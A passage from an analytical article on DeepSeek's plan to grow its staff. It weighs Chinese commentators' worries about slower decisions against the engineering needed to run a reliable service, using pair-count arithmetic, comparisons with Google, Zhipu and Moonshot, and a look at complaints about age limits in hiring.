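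Both commentaries expected DeepSeek to benefit from growing but worried about what it would lose. 字母榜, which described the risk more fully, attributed DeepSeek's early advantage partly to how quickly it made decisions. Researchers and engineers worked together with little friction, so judgements about direction quickly reached model training, system optimisation and open releases. 字母榜 warned that the company could miss opportunities if many layers of managers had to approve decisions such as whether to try a new idea at once, put an engineering improvement straight into training, or keep betting on a technical approach.

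Adding people can lead to more meetings, and filling out departments can lengthen approvals. 字母榜 gave the hypothetical example of a technical question that someone should settle quickly, but that turns into a long negotiation once the safety, product, commercial, brand and legal staff all have a say. TMTPost added that an organisation loses focus if it grows faster than its management system can handle, even when its eventual size would have been manageable.

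### Counting the pairs

Neither commentary put numbers on the problem, but doubling a company's staff roughly quadruples the number of pairs of people who might need to coordinate. In a company of *n* people, each person has *n* − 1 colleagues. Multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. That is 19,900 pairs for 200 people, 79,800 for 400 and 499,500 for 1,000.

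If everyone spoke to every colleague for five minutes a week, each person would spend about 17 hours a week on this at 200 people. That would rise to 33 hours, most of a working week, at 400 people and to 83 hours at 1,000.

No company works like this, because teams and reporting lines mean that most pairs of people don't have to coordinate. Suppose people work in teams of ten, including a leader, and ten teams make up a division. The ten team leaders in a division coordinate with one another, and one of them heads the division. The division heads also coordinate with one another. Everyone else deals only with their own team.

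| Staff | Possible pairs | Pairs that coordinate in this structure | Share of a person's colleagues in other divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 19,900 | 991 | 50% |
| 400 | 79,800 | 1,986 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4,995 | 90% |

The number of working relationships now grows only in proportion to the staff, at about five pairs per employee, but messages between divisions have to pass through more people. A researcher's question for an engineer in another division goes through the team leader, the division head, the other division head and the other team leader, which makes five handoffs. If each handoff takes a working day, the engineer gets the question after a week and the researcher gets the answer a week later. As the company grows from 200 to 400 people, the share of colleagues who are five handoffs away rises from half to three quarters.

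With 400 people, this structure has 40 team leaders, many of them probably good researchers or engineers who now spend part of the week in meetings. A leader can also stop an idea before anyone else hears of it. The redesign of attention used in DeepSeek's V2 began with one young researcher, and a sceptical leader might have stopped it early.

DeepSeek can avoid some of this by letting people go around the hierarchy. Someone designing a new kind of attention needs to talk directly to the engineer who will make it run fast, but not to the finance office. Clear boundaries between pieces of software also help. For example, developers can replace one plugin in DeepSeek Harness without changing the others, so they have less to discuss with the people who wrote them. The unconfirmed transcript of Liang's investor meeting suggests that he wanted strict reporting lines only in some departments.

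### Google, Moonshot and Zhipu

字母榜 cited Google as a warning. Google's researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the company had plenty of talent, computers and products, but it was late to coding agents. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, admitted it was "a bit behind", and co-founder Sergey Brin urged staff in an internal memo to close the gap urgently. By then, many developers had already adopted Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

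Google had also just lost several leading researchers. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Shazeer had also left in 2021 because Google was slow to make decisions, according to 字母榜. Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring him back.

Google's example is better evidence that a very large company can be slow to turn research into products than that a company of 400 will be. Google already had tens of thousands of employees when its researchers published the Transformer in 2017, so its size had not stopped them from inventing it. The researchers who left went to companies with thousands of employees, several times more than DeepSeek would have even if it reached 1,000. 字母榜 itself acknowledged that shares in unlisted AI companies helped attract them. Google's Gemini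 also still led V4-Pro slightly in DeepSeek's own reasoning tests.

DeepSeek's Chinese competitors are closer to it in size. 白鲸实验室 reported that Zhipu had 883 employees in 2025, according to its prospectus, and about 1,000 in 2026, according to outside estimates. The outlet described Moonshot, with around 300 people, as the only independent developer of general models still competing that had kept its team small. Zhipu's 2025 figure is more reliable because a company has to defend its prospectus to regulators, while the Moonshot figure is the outlet's own understanding.

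Comparing Zhipu with Moonshot gives little support to either side. Zhipu had about 900 people and Moonshot about 300, yet their models performed about equally in DeepSeek's April tests of agent work, and both companies ranked ahead of DeepSeek in September. A company of either size can evidently build a strong model.

Tao reported in the Global Times, citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, that DeepSeek had more than 300 employees by the release of V4. That figure supports McCarty's estimate, the highest from June. If Jiemian is right, DeepSeek was already as large as Moonshot in June and planned to at least double.

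### The reply: somebody has to run the service

白鲸实验室 responded most directly to those who regretted that the team would no longer be small. It wrote that looking after the Harness community, managing its plugins and keeping the online service stable was far more work than a few researchers could handle. 字母榜 agreed despite its worries, arguing that a capable model attracts users but they only feel safe staying if it is reliable. A free user may tolerate a "server busy" message, but a business that has built DeepSeek's model into its daily work can't.

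Chen Jing, vice-president of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, made a similar argument to Tao. Chen said that once a company uses agents in its business, a single outage or delay can cost it money, and that users also care about a model's speed, reliability and price. Chen thought this mattered more now because leading Chinese and American models perform similarly on most tasks, so companies gain less from research alone. That last step is doubtful, because DeepSeek was by its own estimate still behind the best models and so had a reason to invest in research.

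The rest of the argument holds without it. A week has 168 hours and an engineer works about 40 of them, so keeping one engineer on duty at all times takes at least four people, or five allowing for holidays and illness. If ten systems each needed their own specialist on duty, that would take about 50 people, a quarter of a company of 200. Researchers who covered those shifts would have much less time for research. DeepSeek can't leave the shifts empty, because some of its users are online at any hour.

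The criticism and the reply are largely about different people. Adding 50 engineers to keep servers running need not slow a researcher with a new idea for the attention mechanism, as long as the engineers can't veto it. The risk of delay is greater in the research department, which DeepSeek also said it was working to double, and in decisions that involve several departments, such as whether to publish a model's weights. The reply therefore fits the September vacancies, which were all for engineers, better than it fits the full June plan.

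白鲸实验室 concluded that the next test for Liang would be his ability to organise and manage, as well as his technical judgement. It wrote that DeepSeek was growing into something like a large company, which may not have been what he first wanted. The outlet also reported that Cui had asked several small start-up teams for their views as he built up the agent work.

By October, reporters no longer treated the June notice as a surprise. TechNode cited it and the 150 September vacancies as background to a single continuing expansion.

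### Online complaints about age and language

Cui's September advertisement focused on engineers with two to ten years' experience. 智东西 reported an online complaint that DeepSeek wanted engineers in their prime and had effectively excluded anyone over 35. That age is a sensitive subject in China, where many employers prefer younger applicants.

The complaint is right for many engineers. Someone who starts work at 22 with a first degree reaches ten years' experience at 32, and someone who starts at 25 with a master's degree reaches it at 35. But a person who finished a doctorate at 28, or changed careers at 30, could still be within the range at 38 or 40. Chinese readers readily equate years of experience with age. 智东西, for example, wrote that DeepSeek would relax the *age* requirement for outstanding candidates, although the passage it quoted from DeepSeek mentions only years of experience.

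DeepSeek's lower limit was plausible because it needed people who could work on large systems without much training. The upper limit is harder to defend on those grounds, because an engineer who has run servers for 15 years has probably seen more kinds of failure than one who has run them for eight.

This complaint and the earlier argument over the Harness team's language requirement are very weak evidence of what applicants in general thought. The age complaint, as 智东西 reported it, is a single comment. Cui advertised on X, which China blocks, so most people there need special software to read his posts, and those who reply are a small and unusual group. People who feel excluded also have more reason to comment than people who send in a CV. The number of applications by age and the share of candidates who accepted an offer would be much better evidence.
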